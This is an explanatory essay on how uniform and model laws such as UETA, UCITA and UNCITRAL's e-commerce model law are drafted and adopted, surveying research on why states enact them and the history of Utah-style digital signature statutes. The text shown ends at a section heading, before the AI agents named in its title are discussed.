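# Why Uniform Technology Laws Succeed or Stall, and What That Implies for Rules on AI Agents

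## How uniform and model laws are written and adopted

A uniform law is a statute that legal experts draft for many legislatures to enact in the same words. It lets a contract or a child-support order have the same effect on both sides of a state line without a higher level of government taking over the subject. In the United States, most uniform laws come from the Uniform Law Commission (ULC), a body of lawyers whom the states appoint. Older sources call it NCCUSL, short for its official name, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) does comparable work for national legislatures, and many of its texts are called model laws. Neither body can legislate.

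In July 1999 the ULC approved two acts on electronic business. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) gives electronic records and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones, and 49 states have enacted it. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) set contract rules for software licences, and two states enacted it. The same commissioners approved both acts under the same voting rules, so the formal procedure cannot explain the gap. The procedure still matters to the comparison because it determines who had a voice in the drafting and what is counted in the figure of 49.

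### From a proposal to an approved act

The ULC dates from 1892, when 12 commissioners from seven states met in Saratoga, New York. *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary and Rosenberg, 2021) traces its purpose to the founders' fear that conflicting state laws would provoke Congress into passing federal laws that preempted (displaced) the states' own. If the states agreed on common texts, Congress would have less reason to step in.

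Anyone may suggest a project, including a state bar, a government agency, a trade group or a private individual. A nine-member Committee on Scope and Program screens the suggestions and usually recommends a study committee, which reviews existing law and consults interested parties for up to a year. The Uniform Law Commission's *New Project Criteria* says that 12 to 15 studies should start each year and that the best five or six should go on to drafting. The screening is largely about enactment, so committee members weigh the chance of widespread adoption, the likely opposition, any political controversy that would hold the project back, and the risk that Congress will preempt the field. If the screen works as written, low adoption means that an act's sponsors misjudged what legislatures would accept. The committee may still take on a new subject with uncertain prospects, because a chance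 to shape emerging law counts in a project's favour.

Outsiders can take part in drafting a uniform law. The president of the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) appoints a committee of commissioners, and the ULC hires a reporter, usually a law professor, to write the text. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, sends at least one adviser, and other interested groups may send representatives, called observers. According to the ULC's *Types of Committees*, the meetings are open to the public and everyone present may participate fully in the discussion. The committee usually meets for a long weekend two or three times a year, for at least two years. Observers cannot vote, but they can make their case to the reporter throughout that period, which favours organisations that can afford to send the same lawyer every time.

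Each July, the full membership reviews the draft at an annual meeting. Commissioners sit by state, read the act line by line and question the drafters. An act ordinarily must go through this process at two annual meetings. For example, the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a drafting committee on deed fraud, the recording of sham property transfers. Commissioners debated the committee's draft that July, and the earliest it could ordinarily be approved is the 2027 meeting. The public may watch. Present and former commissioners may speak, as may non-voting advisory members from bodies such as the ABA, the committee's own reporter and advisers, and ULC employees when their work comes up. Anyone else needs unanimous consent to speak.

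States vote on final approval of an act. Each delegation has one vote, regardless of the state's size, and casts none if it splits evenly. When Gary and Rosenberg described the rule in 2021, an act needed a majority of the states present and at least twenty votes in favour. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Constitution, Bylaws, and Rules of Procedure for Meetings of the Conference* (2023), an act now needs thirty, although the ULC's February 2026 announcement still gave the old figure. The District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands count as states, which makes 53 possible votes, so the old minimum of twenty was less than two-fifths of the total. A yes vote does not bind the state's legislature, and commissioners must seek enactment only of uniform acts "that are appropriate for their State", so a delegation can vote for an act and then not promote it at home.

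The ULC customarily sends an approved act to the ABA's House of Delegates. ABA approval has no legal effect, but legislators may take notice of it, and the delegates sometimes refuse it. They rejected the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act in 1971 and approved it in 1974 after the ULC amended it. They rejected the Collaborative Law Act in 2010 and, despite amendments, again in 2011. The ULC's Executive Committee can also change an approved act between annual meetings, for instance to address an unforeseen objection. If members from three states object within 30 days, the change waits for the next annual meeting.

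The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a body of law on sales, payments and secured loans that every state has enacted at least in part. The ULC writes it jointly with the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Both organisations must agree to any change to the official text, whereas an ordinary uniform act needs only the ULC's approval.

State legislatures pay for most of the ULC's work. The ULC divides its expenses among the states by population (Kramer 2019, *Vermont and the Uniform Law Commission*). Publishers pay to use the texts, and foundations or federal agencies sometimes fund particular projects. The Falk Foundation supported the UCC's original drafting in the 1940s. Copyright income from the code still helps pay for revising it, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *FAQs*. Commissioners receive no salary. The ULC reimburses their travel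 to committee meetings and asks each state to pay for their travel to the annual meeting.

### From an approved act to a state statute

Approval is followed by some fifty separate legislative campaigns. Commissioners look for a sponsor in their own legislature, and ULC staff will testify on request. In Wisconsin, commissioners first send a new act to the State Bar, whose specialist sections often ask for changes. Legislative drafters then fit the text into the existing statutes. The bill goes through committee and floor like any other and can be amended at each stage. By tradition, the Wisconsin delegation does not push acts that look politically controversial or that would cost the state significant money without a new source of funds.

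Lawyers call a change that one state makes to the common text a non-uniform amendment. States often need such changes to pass an act. The law firm Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) describes two bills that were before the Pennsylvania legislature in the summer of 2026. A uniform act on default judgments against consumer debtors was likely to pass only with changes that would satisfy Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, a legal-aid group. An act requiring police to record interrogations faced opposition from the police union and some district attorneys, and the firm, one of whose partners is the ULC's president, thought it unlikely to pass soon.

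### The international route

The UN General Assembly created UNCITRAL in 1966 and elects its 70 member states for six-year terms. UNCITRAL had 36 seats in 1996, when it finished its Model Law on Electronic Commerce. It develops each text in a working group, which includes every member state and meets once or twice a year. Other states may attend as observers, and UNCITRAL also invites intergovernmental and non-governmental organisations. According to UNCITRAL's *Frequently Asked Questions*, observer states may help look for an acceptable text but cannot formally object or vote, and the invited organisations take no part in decisions.

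The working group's draft goes to the annual session of the full Commission. The formal rule is a majority vote with one vote per member, but according to UNCITRAL, the Commission takes every decision by consensus in practice. Under the American procedure, an act can go to the legislatures even if more than twenty delegations vote against it. A government that dislikes a clause in an UNCITRAL draft therefore has a better chance of getting it softened or removed.

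The Commission adopted the Model Law on Electronic Commerce on 12 June 1996, after considering comments from governments and interested organisations. That December the General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution recommending that all states give the text favourable consideration when they write or revise their laws. The Model Law comes with a Guide to Enactment, which gives background and explanations to the officials who turn the text into a national bill. A parliament may then pass the bill, rewrite it or ignore it.

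Governments generally pay for their own delegates. A trust fund has existed since 1993 to help developing countries with travel, but UNCITRAL notes that it depends entirely on voluntary contributions. The secretariat is a division of the UN's Office of Legal Affairs. The Commission has opened consultations on cheaper ways of working, which UNCITRAL (2026) describes as an effort to "adapt to new realities".

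### Kinds of text and kinds of rule

The ULC divides its acts into uniform acts and model acts. Its Executive Committee designates an act as uniform if it expects many states to enact it and if uniformity among states is a main goal. Any other act is a model act, which states may adapt or enact in part. The label therefore depends partly on a prediction, and the ULC has had to change it. For example, the ULC approved the Uniform Marital Property Act in 1983, but only Wisconsin enacted it, and the ULC later redesignated it as a model act.

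An UNCITRAL model law is close to the American model act. UNCITRAL calls it "a suggested pattern" for lawmakers, who may depart from it as they like, and it has no signatories. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that become parties to it under international law, and they can generally depart from its terms only where it permits reservations. Governments sometimes use a convention as they would a model law. A number of countries have copied provisions of UNCITRAL's 2005 convention on electronic communications in contracts into domestic law without joining it.

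A second distinction, between enabling and regulatory rules, applies to all of these texts. An enabling rule removes a legal obstacle or confirms that something is valid, without telling people how to behave. A regulatory rule imposes duties, limits or penalties. In a survey of its own work, UNCITRAL (2025) describes its electronic commerce texts as enabling "as opposed to regulating". Their core provision is that nobody may deny information legal effect solely because it is in electronic form. The drafters deliberately worded this in the negative, since an electronic contract can still be invalid for the same reasons as a paper one. Two other principles support the provision. Technology neutrality means that the law neither requires nor favours a particular technical method. Functional equivalence means that drafters identify the purpose of a paper formality, such as a signature, and accept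 an electronic method that reliably serves it.

The ULC's Uniform Regulation of Virtual-Currency Businesses Act of 2017 is a regulatory text. It requires a company with more than $35,000 a year in virtual-currency business to get a licence, and one with at least $5,000 to register. Unlike an enabling statute on signatures, it needs a licensing office, with staff, fees and inspections, before it has any effect. Many acts contain both kinds of rule, so the labels "enabling" and "regulatory" fit individual provisions better than whole statutes.

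### What "adopted" can mean

The usual measure of success is enactment, a legislature's passing of the text into law. A legislature may pass the text word for word, pass it with amendments, or write its own statute under the text's influence. For uniform acts, ULC staff or members of the drafting committee decide whether a state's version is virtually identical or substantially similar to the original, so the people who promote an act also judge whether a state has enacted it. They don't count every version, however. Gary and Rosenberg report that Wisconsin's changes are at times so pervasive that the result may no longer count.

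UNCITRAL openly counts adoptions more loosely. Its status table for the Model Law on Electronic Commerce lists legislation "based on or influenced by" the text in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions. Readers can use the table's footnotes to see how the total changes under stricter definitions.

| Entries included | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Everything in the table | 171 |
| Without the US and Canadian entries, which enacted the uniform acts of other bodies | 105 |
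| Also without six laws that the notes describe only as influenced by the Model Law | 99 |
| Also without 18 more laws that do not follow it on certification and electronic signatures | 81 |

The largest drop comes from North America. All 53 American entries are enactments of UETA, in 49 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and all 13 Canadian entries are enactments of a Canadian uniform act. UNCITRAL describes both acts in a note as "influenced by the Model Law and the principles on which it is based". That is a fair description of their origins, but it means that every state that passed UETA is counted as a success for both the ULC and UNCITRAL. Federal countries also raise the total because each province or state is a separate entry. The United States, Canada and Australia together supply 75 of the 171. The United Kingdom is among the 88 states because of entries for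 nine Crown Dependencies and overseas territories, but has no entry itself.

The table can also undercount enactments, because it includes only those reported to the secretariat. UNCITRAL calls it "only indicative". The secretariat surveyed governments in 2025, and the 23 that replied generally thought they had implemented UNCITRAL's texts more fully than its website showed. The secretariat took the replies as a reason to review the list.

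## Why states adopted some uniform laws and not others, 1906 to 1999

Every state has enacted at least part of the UCC, but Kobayashi and Ribstein's *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (1999) found that the acts the ULC writes without a partner are enacted by far fewer states on average. By the late 1990s, when commissioners were drafting their acts on electronic business, scholars had several explanations for the difference. Economists expected a state to enact a common text when its trade made differences between state laws expensive. Law professors who had studied the drafting process thought enactment depended more on which industries sent lawyers to the meetings. The trade explanation has since been tested statistically on an act from 1906.

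### Trade links and the Uniform Sales Act

The Uniform Sales Act, drafted by Samuel Williston, a leading contracts scholar, was the first serious attempt to give the states a uniform sales law. Between 1906 and 1947, 34 of the 48 states enacted it, and the other 14 never did. Smythe (2008), in *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States But Not Others?*, begins with the cost of trading across state lines. A manufacturer selling into a state with unfamiliar sales law must either research that law or write a longer contract to guard against it. States with large manufacturers therefore had the most to gain from a uniform law, and the gain grew with each trading partner that enacted it.

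Smythe tested this idea with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an event will happen in a given year to a subject that has not yet experienced it. Each state stays in the data until it enacts the Act and then drops out. If p is the chance of enactment, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a fact about the state at that time. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of enactment. Raising x₁ by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁, and Smythe reports this multiplier, called the odds ratio, for every variable.

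Two of the variables count earlier enactments in other states. One covers states that shared any of 17 major transport systems with the state in question (15 railroad systems, the Great Lakes and the Mississippi). The other covers bordering states that shared none of them. Smythe counted enactments only up to the end of the previous year, because two states acting in the same year might influence each other. The model also records whether a state belonged to the manufacturing core, a group of eight northeastern and midwestern states. Historians had suggested two more variables. The model includes whether the state had a bar association, because organised lawyers might have promoted codification in the twentieth century, and whether it had joined the Union, because new states might have codified early to settle their institutions.

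In Smythe's first model, an earlier enactment by a neighbour with no transport link raised a state's odds of enactment by almost 80%, and one by a transport-linked state raised them by about 12%. States in the manufacturing core had 6.3 times the odds of other states. Bar associations made no detectable difference. Territories had seven times the odds of states, but Smythe attributes that result entirely to Arizona, which enacted the Act in 1907, five years before statehood.

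Smythe describes these changes in odds as changes in likelihood, which overstates the larger ones. A state with a 5% chance of enacting the Act in a given year has odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. An unconnected neighbour's enactment multiplies those odds by 1.80, to about 0.095, which is a probability of 8.6%. The table makes the same conversion for other variables, using the first model and a second one that adds a variable for southern states.

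| Change from the 5% baseline | Odds ratio, first model | Chance in the year | Odds ratio, with southern variable | Chance in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unconnected neighbour has enacted | 1.80 | 8.6% | 1.44 | 7.1% |
| One transport-linked state has enacted | 1.12 | 5.6% | 1.10 | 5.5% |
| The state is in the manufacturing core | 6.28 | 24.9% | 3.22 | 14.5% |
| The state is southern | not included | | 0.19 | 1.0% |

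Small differences in the yearly chance of enactment add up. Over ten years, a steady 5% chance gives a 40% probability of enactment, and a steady 8.6% chance gives about 60%. A single transport link has a small effect, but most states shared a railroad or waterway with many others. Enactments by five linked states raise the odds about as much as enactment by one neighbouring state without a link.

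The South accounts for most of the Act's failure to spread. Only two southern states, Arkansas and Tennessee, enacted it, and in the South neither neighbours nor the national transport network had a statistically significant effect on whether a state did so. When Smythe divided the network into regions, an enactment by another state on the Union Pacific railroad multiplied a state's odds of enacting the Act by almost four, while one on the northeastern network made almost no difference. Arkansas and Tennessee lay on the Mississippi, and Smythe suggests that the river trade gave them a stake in interstate commerce that most of the South lacked.

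The direction of these results deserves more trust than their size. The most detailed version of the model estimates 14 effects from at most 34 enactments. The paper also reports the same goodness-of-fit figure for three different models, which cannot be right because one of them adds the highly significant southern variable. The data do not cover every year from 1906 to 1947. If they did, the 14 states that never enacted the Act would alone supply 588 observations, but Smythe has 393 in total, probably because manufacturing figures exist only for 15 census years. Some of the neighbour effect may also come from conditions that neighbouring states share.

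Every state that had refused the Act, except Louisiana, later adopted its replacement, the UCC's Article 2 on sales. One possible reason, which Smythe cites, is that some states accepted Article 2 only because it came with rules on payments and finance that they wanted.

### The pull of a common rule

The neighbour effect fits a more general argument that legal rules have network effects, meaning that a rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. Kozuka (2007), in *The Economic Implications of Uniformity in Law*, illustrates this with traffic. Suppose two countries each gain 10 if both drive on the same side of the road and lose 5 if they don't. Neither side is better in itself, but agreement is worth 15 to each country. A country will still change sides only if 15 exceeds the cost of changing, and Britain and Japan have kept to the left. The benefit is often smaller in trade, because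 firms can remove most of the inconvenience of differing laws by contract. Kozuka therefore expects few states to adopt a text for uniformity alone. They also need to think it improves on their own law or shuts out a worse one.

For commercial law, the network consists mainly of court decisions, standard forms and business habits. When many states enact the same text, a ruling in one state helps lawyers in the others, and a company can design one ordering process for the whole country. The first few states to enact a text get little of this benefit. An act may therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly, or stall because too few states adopted it early.

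A network can also keep a bad rule in place. Kozuka's example is the 1956 convention on international road haulage, which so many countries have joined that they have trouble raising its outdated cap on carriers' liability. Kobayashi and Ribstein accept that a uniform act could in theory move states away from an inferior standard, but point out that it could just as easily lock one in. In their view, network theory cannot establish whether the ULC's text is better than the one states would have reached by copying each other.

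States might also copy each other simply to avoid standing out. Magnuson argues this in *The Race to the Middle*, contrary to the usual assumption that competing states race towards very strict or very lax regulation. Kobayashi and Ribstein found no sign of such copying in the laws on partnerships and similar business forms, the only area where they report looking for it.

### Which proposals the states accepted

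Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, classified the ULC's proposals across all areas of state law by whether a cost-benefit analysis favoured uniformity. The result depended on whether people could deal with differing laws themselves. Two companies signing a large or long-term contract can choose which state's law will govern it, at little cost compared with the sums involved. The victim of a road accident cannot agree on the law with the driver beforehand, and a buyer in a quick, small sale has no reason to bargain over it.

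States tended to adopt acts of the second kind widely, including those on torts and short-term commercial contracts, and to reject acts on matters that the parties could settle by contract. The paper concluded that legislatures sort the proposals sensibly, but that the ULC proposes many laws where uniformity isn't worth having and its influence gets some of them enacted anyway.

States whose legislatures had few resources enacted more of the ULC's proposals, perhaps because they relied on it for drafting. They may also have been less able to examine a complex statute, so their higher enactment rate could partly reflect weaker scrutiny. Acts that the ULC labelled "model" and did not push for uniform enactment were adopted by fewer states than those it labelled "uniform". This is weak evidence that the ULC's promotion works, because the ULC chooses the label partly by how many states it expects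 to enact the act, so the difference would appear even if promotion had no effect.

Kobayashi and Ribstein were more critical in a later paper, *The non-uniformity of uniform laws* (2009), which studied the ULC's two acts on limited liability companies. These companies are taxed like partnerships but protect their owners from the firm's debts. Few states enacted the first act, and its 2006 replacement repeated many of its problems. Kobayashi and Ribstein had already shown that a competing model law from the American Bar Association produced more uniformity. The ULC could have copied provisions that most states already had, and they blame its failure to do so on the political methods it uses to seek agreement.

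Their 1999 article describes how this can happen. Drafters strike bargains among the groups taking part, and these bargains can produce rules that no state has. The ULC then asks legislatures to adopt the whole act, including provisions that didn't need to be uniform. Revisions come in bursts years apart, and during each one some states have the old text and others the new. This is a narrow case, though, because it comes from business law. The 1996 theory already predicted that uniform acts would do badly there, since founders can choose the state in which they organise a company.

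### Letting the parties choose the law

Kobayashi and Ribstein argue that the better route to uniformity is to enforce contracts that name a governing law. If one state passes a good statute on software licences, buyers and sellers anywhere can choose it in their contracts. Court decisions and standard forms then build up around that statute, much as they have around Delaware's corporate law. On this view, uniformity depends on how many transactions use the same law, so an act passed by only one state could become the national standard.

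Kozuka's article contains a useful test of this proposal, in which a seller and a buyer choose between two laws. State A's law is sound. State B's law is poor for ordinary business, but it has a 1% chance of giving the seller a windfall, for instance by excusing a failure to deliver too easily. A uniform law, drafted as a compromise, falls in between. The expected gains are as follows.

| Governing law | Seller | Buyer | Total |
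|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 298 | 502 | 800 |
| State B | 307 | 198 | 505 |
| Uniform law | 299 | 302 | 601 |

The seller prefers B by 9, and the buyer prefers A by 304. If they can bargain, the buyer pays the seller between 9 and 304 to accept A, and no uniform law is needed. If the seller can insist on B, the total falls to 505, and even a mediocre uniform law would improve on that. Contractual choice therefore works best when the parties really negotiate.

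Consumers don't negotiate software licences, but Kobayashi and Ribstein argue that prices protect them. Suppose a term is worth $20 to the seller and costs the buyer $30. Buyers who understand it will pay $30 less for the product, so the seller loses $10 by including it. Sellers can't easily tell informed buyers from uninformed ones, so they must offer everyone terms that satisfy the informed. The argument holds only if enough buyers know what the terms say. In 1999 Kobayashi and Ribstein assumed that the software market had enough of these buyers, but they didn't count them.

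States may also refuse to enforce the clause because it could let a company escape their consumer protection laws. Kobayashi and Ribstein expect this resistance to weaken as states compete for business. Linarelli (2002), in *The Economics of Uniform Laws and Uniform Lawmaking*, points out that choosing a law is costly in Europe because the parties must first understand the alternatives, and countries' contract laws there differ far more than those of American states.

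### Who shapes the text

The economic accounts mostly take an act's text as given. Schwartz and Scott (1995), in *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures*, asked why drafting bodies write the texts they do. They treated the ULC and the ALI, its partner on the UCC, as private legislatures and borrowed a method from the study of Congress. The method predicts which proposals will survive, based on what members want and how the procedure turns those preferences into votes.

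Members of both bodies tend to be comfortable with existing law and want to protect their reputations for prudence. Most are not specialists in the subject under discussion and have little time to consider it. The ALI's annual meeting, for example, spends at most a day and a half on any one topic. Because they find it hard to judge an unfamiliar reform and safe to reject it, the model predicts a strong bias towards the status quo.

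The remaining predictions depend on who lobbies:

- If no organised group takes an interest, academic reformers lead the project. They cannot get clear new rules past the cautious majority, so they settle for vague standards that leave the decision to judges. Scott, in *The Rise and Fall of Article 2* (2002), explains the sales article of the UCC in this way.
- If a single group dominates, it supplies the information that members lack, and the result is precise rules in its favour. The standard examples are the UCC's articles on cheques, bank deposits and secured loans, which favour banks and finance companies.
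- If strong groups compete, the body adopts vague standards or becomes paralysed. An ordinary legislature can trade votes on one bill for votes on another, but uniform law drafters work on one act for years and have little to trade.

Schwartz and Scott described their evidence as largely anecdote and impression, drawn from business law. In a later reply to critics, *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, Schwartz pointed out that the model had correctly predicted that the revised article on secured loans would contain mainly precise rules, and that no critic had offered a rival theory that did so. That gives the model some support, but these predictions are about the wording of a text, not directly about how many states will enact it.

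Kobayashi and Ribstein's 1999 article helps explain how industries influence uniform laws. An industry can lobby one drafting committee more cheaply than 50 legislatures. The commissioners have few resources to check the industry's factual claims, and they want states to enact their work, so they listen to groups that could help or block a bill. Legislatures may then assume the act is the work of neutral experts and, once they have enacted it, may hesitate to change it for fear of breaking uniformity.

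Kathleen Patchel made a similar case about the UCC in a 1993 *Minnesota Law Review* article, which criticised the code's treatment of consumers and described state enactment of its revisions as almost "pro forma". Attendance was central to this criticism, because a bank can afford to follow the drafting meetings for years and a small consumer group usually can't. Hillebrand (1997), in *The Uniform Commercial Code Drafting Process*, called such obstacles structural barriers to full consideration of consumers' interests.

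Groups that lose during drafting can still lobby the legislatures, however. After the 1990 revision of the UCC's articles on cheques and bank deposits, consumer lobbyists in California won several amendments to the official text, according to Overby's *Modeling UCC Drafting* (1996). The paper also includes a census of the 322 commissioners of the time. About half were in private practice and a quarter were state officials or employees, while only 3% worked for businesses. The influence that Patchel and others complained of therefore came mainly through observers and advisers.

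Edward Janger's 1998 article in the *Iowa Law Review* tried to specify when the uniform law process would fail. It focused on spillovers, the costs that one state's law imposes on residents of another. Kobayashi and Ribstein give a software example. A state that wants to attract software companies has reason to keep buyers' rights weak, because it gets the jobs while many buyers live elsewhere. A uniform act could in principle forbid this, but legislators who gain from the spillover will refuse to enact it, and drafters who want enactments will avoid writing it. Janger proposed federal law instead. Kobayashi and Ribstein agreed that uniform acts cannot cure spillovers but opposed federal law, because no one can escape a bad federal law by dealing under another state's law.

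### The defence of the process

Overby replied that the critics had assumed an agreement on goals that did not exist. Under the ULC's own policy, sharp disagreement among the states about the social or economic questions a project raised counted against it. Consumer protection was such a question, and the drafters of the original UCC had largely avoided it too. In Overby's view, a ULC that pursued controversial reforms would be departing from its purpose. This is a fair defence of leaving a subject alone, but a weaker defence of an act that settles a controversial question in one side's favour. Schwartz and Scott themselves wanted the ULC to keep to technical subjects on which society already agreed.

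Linarelli objected that critics should ask whether the ULC writes better law than legislatures would have written without it. Interest groups influence uniform lawmaking, as the critics show, but they also influence ordinary legislatures, sometimes to keep laws different. For example, he traces Britain's refusal to join the UN convention on international sales partly to London's commercial lawyers, who profit from legal diversity. Schwartz and Scott guessed that an ordinary legislature would do better because it has better ways of finding facts and settling conflicts between groups. Neither side had data that could decide the matter.

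Defenders also point to results. Rasmussen observes in *The Uneasy Case Against the Uniform Commercial Code* that the code achieved its aim of uniformity "to a remarkable extent". Stein argues in *Strengthening Federalism* that uniform state law keeps the states a workable alternative to Congress on matters that need a single rule. But Kobayashi and Ribstein (2011), in *Law as a Byproduct*, see uniform lawmaking as a way of "cartelizing state laws". In their view, states that agree on one text stop competing to offer people better law, as companies in a cartel stop competing on price.

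### An act with one industry behind it

These explanations make different predictions about an act that one concentrated industry wants.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Trade costs | The industry's home states enact first, followed by their neighbours and trading partners |
| Efficient sorting | Enactment depends on the type of transaction, and is wide for quick, standardised deals and thin for large negotiated ones |
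| Private legislatures | The text has precise rules in the industry's favour if nobody organised opposes it, and is vague or never finished if rivals attend |
| Unequal attendance | The text favours the industry, and excluded groups then seek amendments or defeat in the legislatures |
| Spillovers | States that are home to the industry enact, and states with mostly customers have reason to resist |
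| Network effects | Enactment starts slowly, then speeds up or stalls |

The trade-cost and spillover explanations both predict that the industry's home states will adopt an act first, so the decisive evidence is what happens after the first few enactments. If the act lowers the cost of trade for everyone, customers' states should follow, but if it shifts costs onto customers, their states should hold back or pass laws against it.

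An industry's backing can be enough to get a law widely adopted when no organised group stands to lose from it. The Motion Picture Association of America persuaded 41 states to adopt its model law against filming in cinemas, even though there was no uniform act on the subject. People who record films illegally rarely have lobbyists to oppose such laws.

The software licensing act was a harder test because well-organised groups both supported and opposed it. Kobayashi and Ribstein wrote about it in 1999, before any state had enacted it. Under their own sorting theory, states should accept the act, since it covered many quick, standardised sales. They nevertheless expected it to do poorly because it had lost its place in the UCC and had already attracted much opposition.

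## Signature laws tied to one technology, 1995 to 2014

Utah passed its Digital Signature Act in March 1995, before the ULC began drafting its act on electronic transactions in 1996. The Utah act was the first comprehensive statute on signing documents by computer, and state officials promoted it elsewhere as a model. Its drafters chose one technical method, public-key cryptography, and wrote rules on licensing, liability and evidence around it. Lawyers use "digital signature" for a signature that relies on this method and "electronic signature" for any electronic mark that serves as a signature, such as a typed name or a click on a button.

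### How a public-key signature works

A supplier that receives an order from a stranger over the internet can't easily tell who sent it or whether someone altered it on the way. Public-key cryptography, which dates from 1976, lets the supplier check both.

1. Her software generates two linked numbers, called keys. She keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.
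2. The software runs the order through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number called a digest. Even a small change to the order produces a different digest.
3. The software encrypts the digest with Susan's private key. The result is the digital signature, which she sends along with the readable order.
4. The supplier's software decrypts the signature with Susan's public key to recover the digest. It also computes a digest from the order that arrived. If the two match, the signature came from Susan's private key and the order has not changed.

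Small numbers can illustrate RSA, the leading method in the 1990s. Suppose Susan's public key is the pair 33 and 3, her private key is 7, and the digest of her order is 4. To sign, her software raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. To verify, the supplier's software raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and again takes the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 4, the original digest. If someone had changed the order so that its digest became 5, the check would fail. Anyone could break this key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are too large to factor in practice.

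A match proves only that someone used a particular private key. A forger could create a pair of keys and publish the public one under Susan's name. To prevent this, a company called a certification authority checks Susan's identity and issues a certificate, an electronic document that links her name to her public key. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key, and a higher authority certifies that key. In Utah, the highest authority was a division of the state's commerce department. Because thieves sometimes obtain private keys, authorities also publish lists of revoked certificates, which the supplier should check before relying on a signature.

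### Who bore the loss in Utah

Licensing was voluntary, but only certificates from licensed authorities carried the act's legal advantages. A licensed authority needed a secure computer system, trained staff, a financial guarantee and a yearly audit. The act divided the risk of fraud and error among three parties.

| Party | Main duty | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Certification authority | Check the subscriber's identity and follow the act's procedures | Nothing for a forged signature if it complied; for a faulty certificate, direct losses up to a limit stated in the certificate |
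| Subscriber, who holds the certificate | Take reasonable care of the private key | The whole loss if careless, with no cap |
| Recipient of the signed document | Rely on the signature only where that is reasonable | The loss from a forgery if reliance was unreasonable |

If a digital signature matched a licensed authority's certificate, the act also required Utah's courts to presume that the signature was the subscriber's and that the subscriber had meant to sign. The act treated a digitally signed document as if the signer had acknowledged it before a notary. The drafters wrote that the presumptions only required a challenger to produce evidence first. In *Misplaced Priorities*, Biddle (1996) argued that the burden was much heavier, because courts generally demand clear and convincing evidence from anyone who attacks an acknowledged document.

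In an example Biddle adapted from the drafters' commentary, Susan keeps her private key on a floppy disk. A hacker uses a virus to copy the key, signs a $10,000 electronic cheque on her account and disappears. To escape the loss, Susan must go to court and prove both that she did not sign and that she took reasonable care of the key. The act gave no guidance on whether letting a virus onto one's computer is careless. Her certification authority owes nothing if it followed the rules.

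Federal law would probably have protected Susan from this loss. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act usually limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 and puts the burden of proof on the bank, and Biddle argued that it would override Utah's rules for such payments. The Act would not have helped her with a forged contract to buy $10,000 worth of goods, whereas a consumer who paid by credit card risked at most $50, however careless they were.

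The text therefore favoured certification authorities, although that industry barely existed when Utah's drafters were writing. The Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world* traced the act to the state courts, which wanted a secure way to receive documents, and reported that bankers also supported it. The act's principal drafter, Alan Asay, later worked for CertCo, which supplied the technology at the top of Utah's system. According to American Banker's *Certco Legal Expert Jumps to Zions Unit*, he then moved to Digital Signature Trust, the first company to get a licence. Digital Signature Trust did not exist when Utah passed the act, so it could not have lobbied for it.

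In *Legislating Market Winners* (1997), Biddle argued that signature laws tied to one technology imposed a business model that the market would not have produced. Melling, in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act*, replied that legislatures could avoid this by writing default rules that private contracts could replace, though Melling also wanted better protection for consumers against fraud. Replaceable defaults suit companies that already deal with each other, but legislators had promoted these laws mainly for strangers, who had no contract that could change the defaults.

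### The statutes that followed

By April 1996 at least nine states had passed or were considering digital signature bills. Biddle found that Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Michigan and Washington had modelled bills directly on Utah's act. Georgia's bill died in committee, and Arizona's legislators amended theirs until it no longer followed Utah's. California passed a narrower law, which Rhode Island considered copying.

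The American Bar Association's Information Security Committee worked for three years on a model act that could have offered the states an alternative. It planned to release the act in June 1995 but postponed it indefinitely. The committee's chair cited a probable lack of consensus and the ULC's interest in drafting its own text. One member said a majority thought legislation like Utah's was unnecessary. According to the minutes of Utah's drafting committee, many states believed Utah's act was the model act.

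Washington State passed its Electronic Authentication Act in March 1996. The secretary of state licensed certification authorities and kept a public list of them, but the legislature barred the rules from taking effect before January 1998.

Illinois's Electronic Commerce Security Act of 1998 was more flexible. Any electronic signature could satisfy a legal requirement for a signature, but a "secure" one was also presumed to belong to the person it identified. The presumption applied only if the recipient had checked the signature by a reliable procedure that the parties had agreed on or the secretary of state had certified. Public-key signatures and other methods could qualify.

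Some lawyers described the advantage of the secure tier as "non-repudiation", a term from computer security for evidence that a signer cannot falsely deny. *The Emperor's New Clothes* (Winn, 2001) criticised one such account of the Illinois law for confusing a technical function with a legal result. The mathematics links a document to a key, but the signer's difficulty in denying the signature came from the burden of proof the legislature had imposed.

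By October 1997, 36 states had passed or were considering laws on electronic commerce or digital signatures, according to Senate subcommittee testimony by J. Scott Lowry, the president of Digital Signature Trust (*Prepared Testimony of Mr. J. Scott Lowry*, 1997). Lowry called laws that only recognised electronic documents and signatures "thin", and laws that also regulated certification and liability "thick". His company was a few weeks from receiving its licence under Utah's law, the leading thick one, but he urged Congress to pass a thin law. He did not know which state's law would apply when the company issued a certificate to someone outside Utah, and he wanted businesses to be free to divide risks by contract.

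### Few users, then repeal

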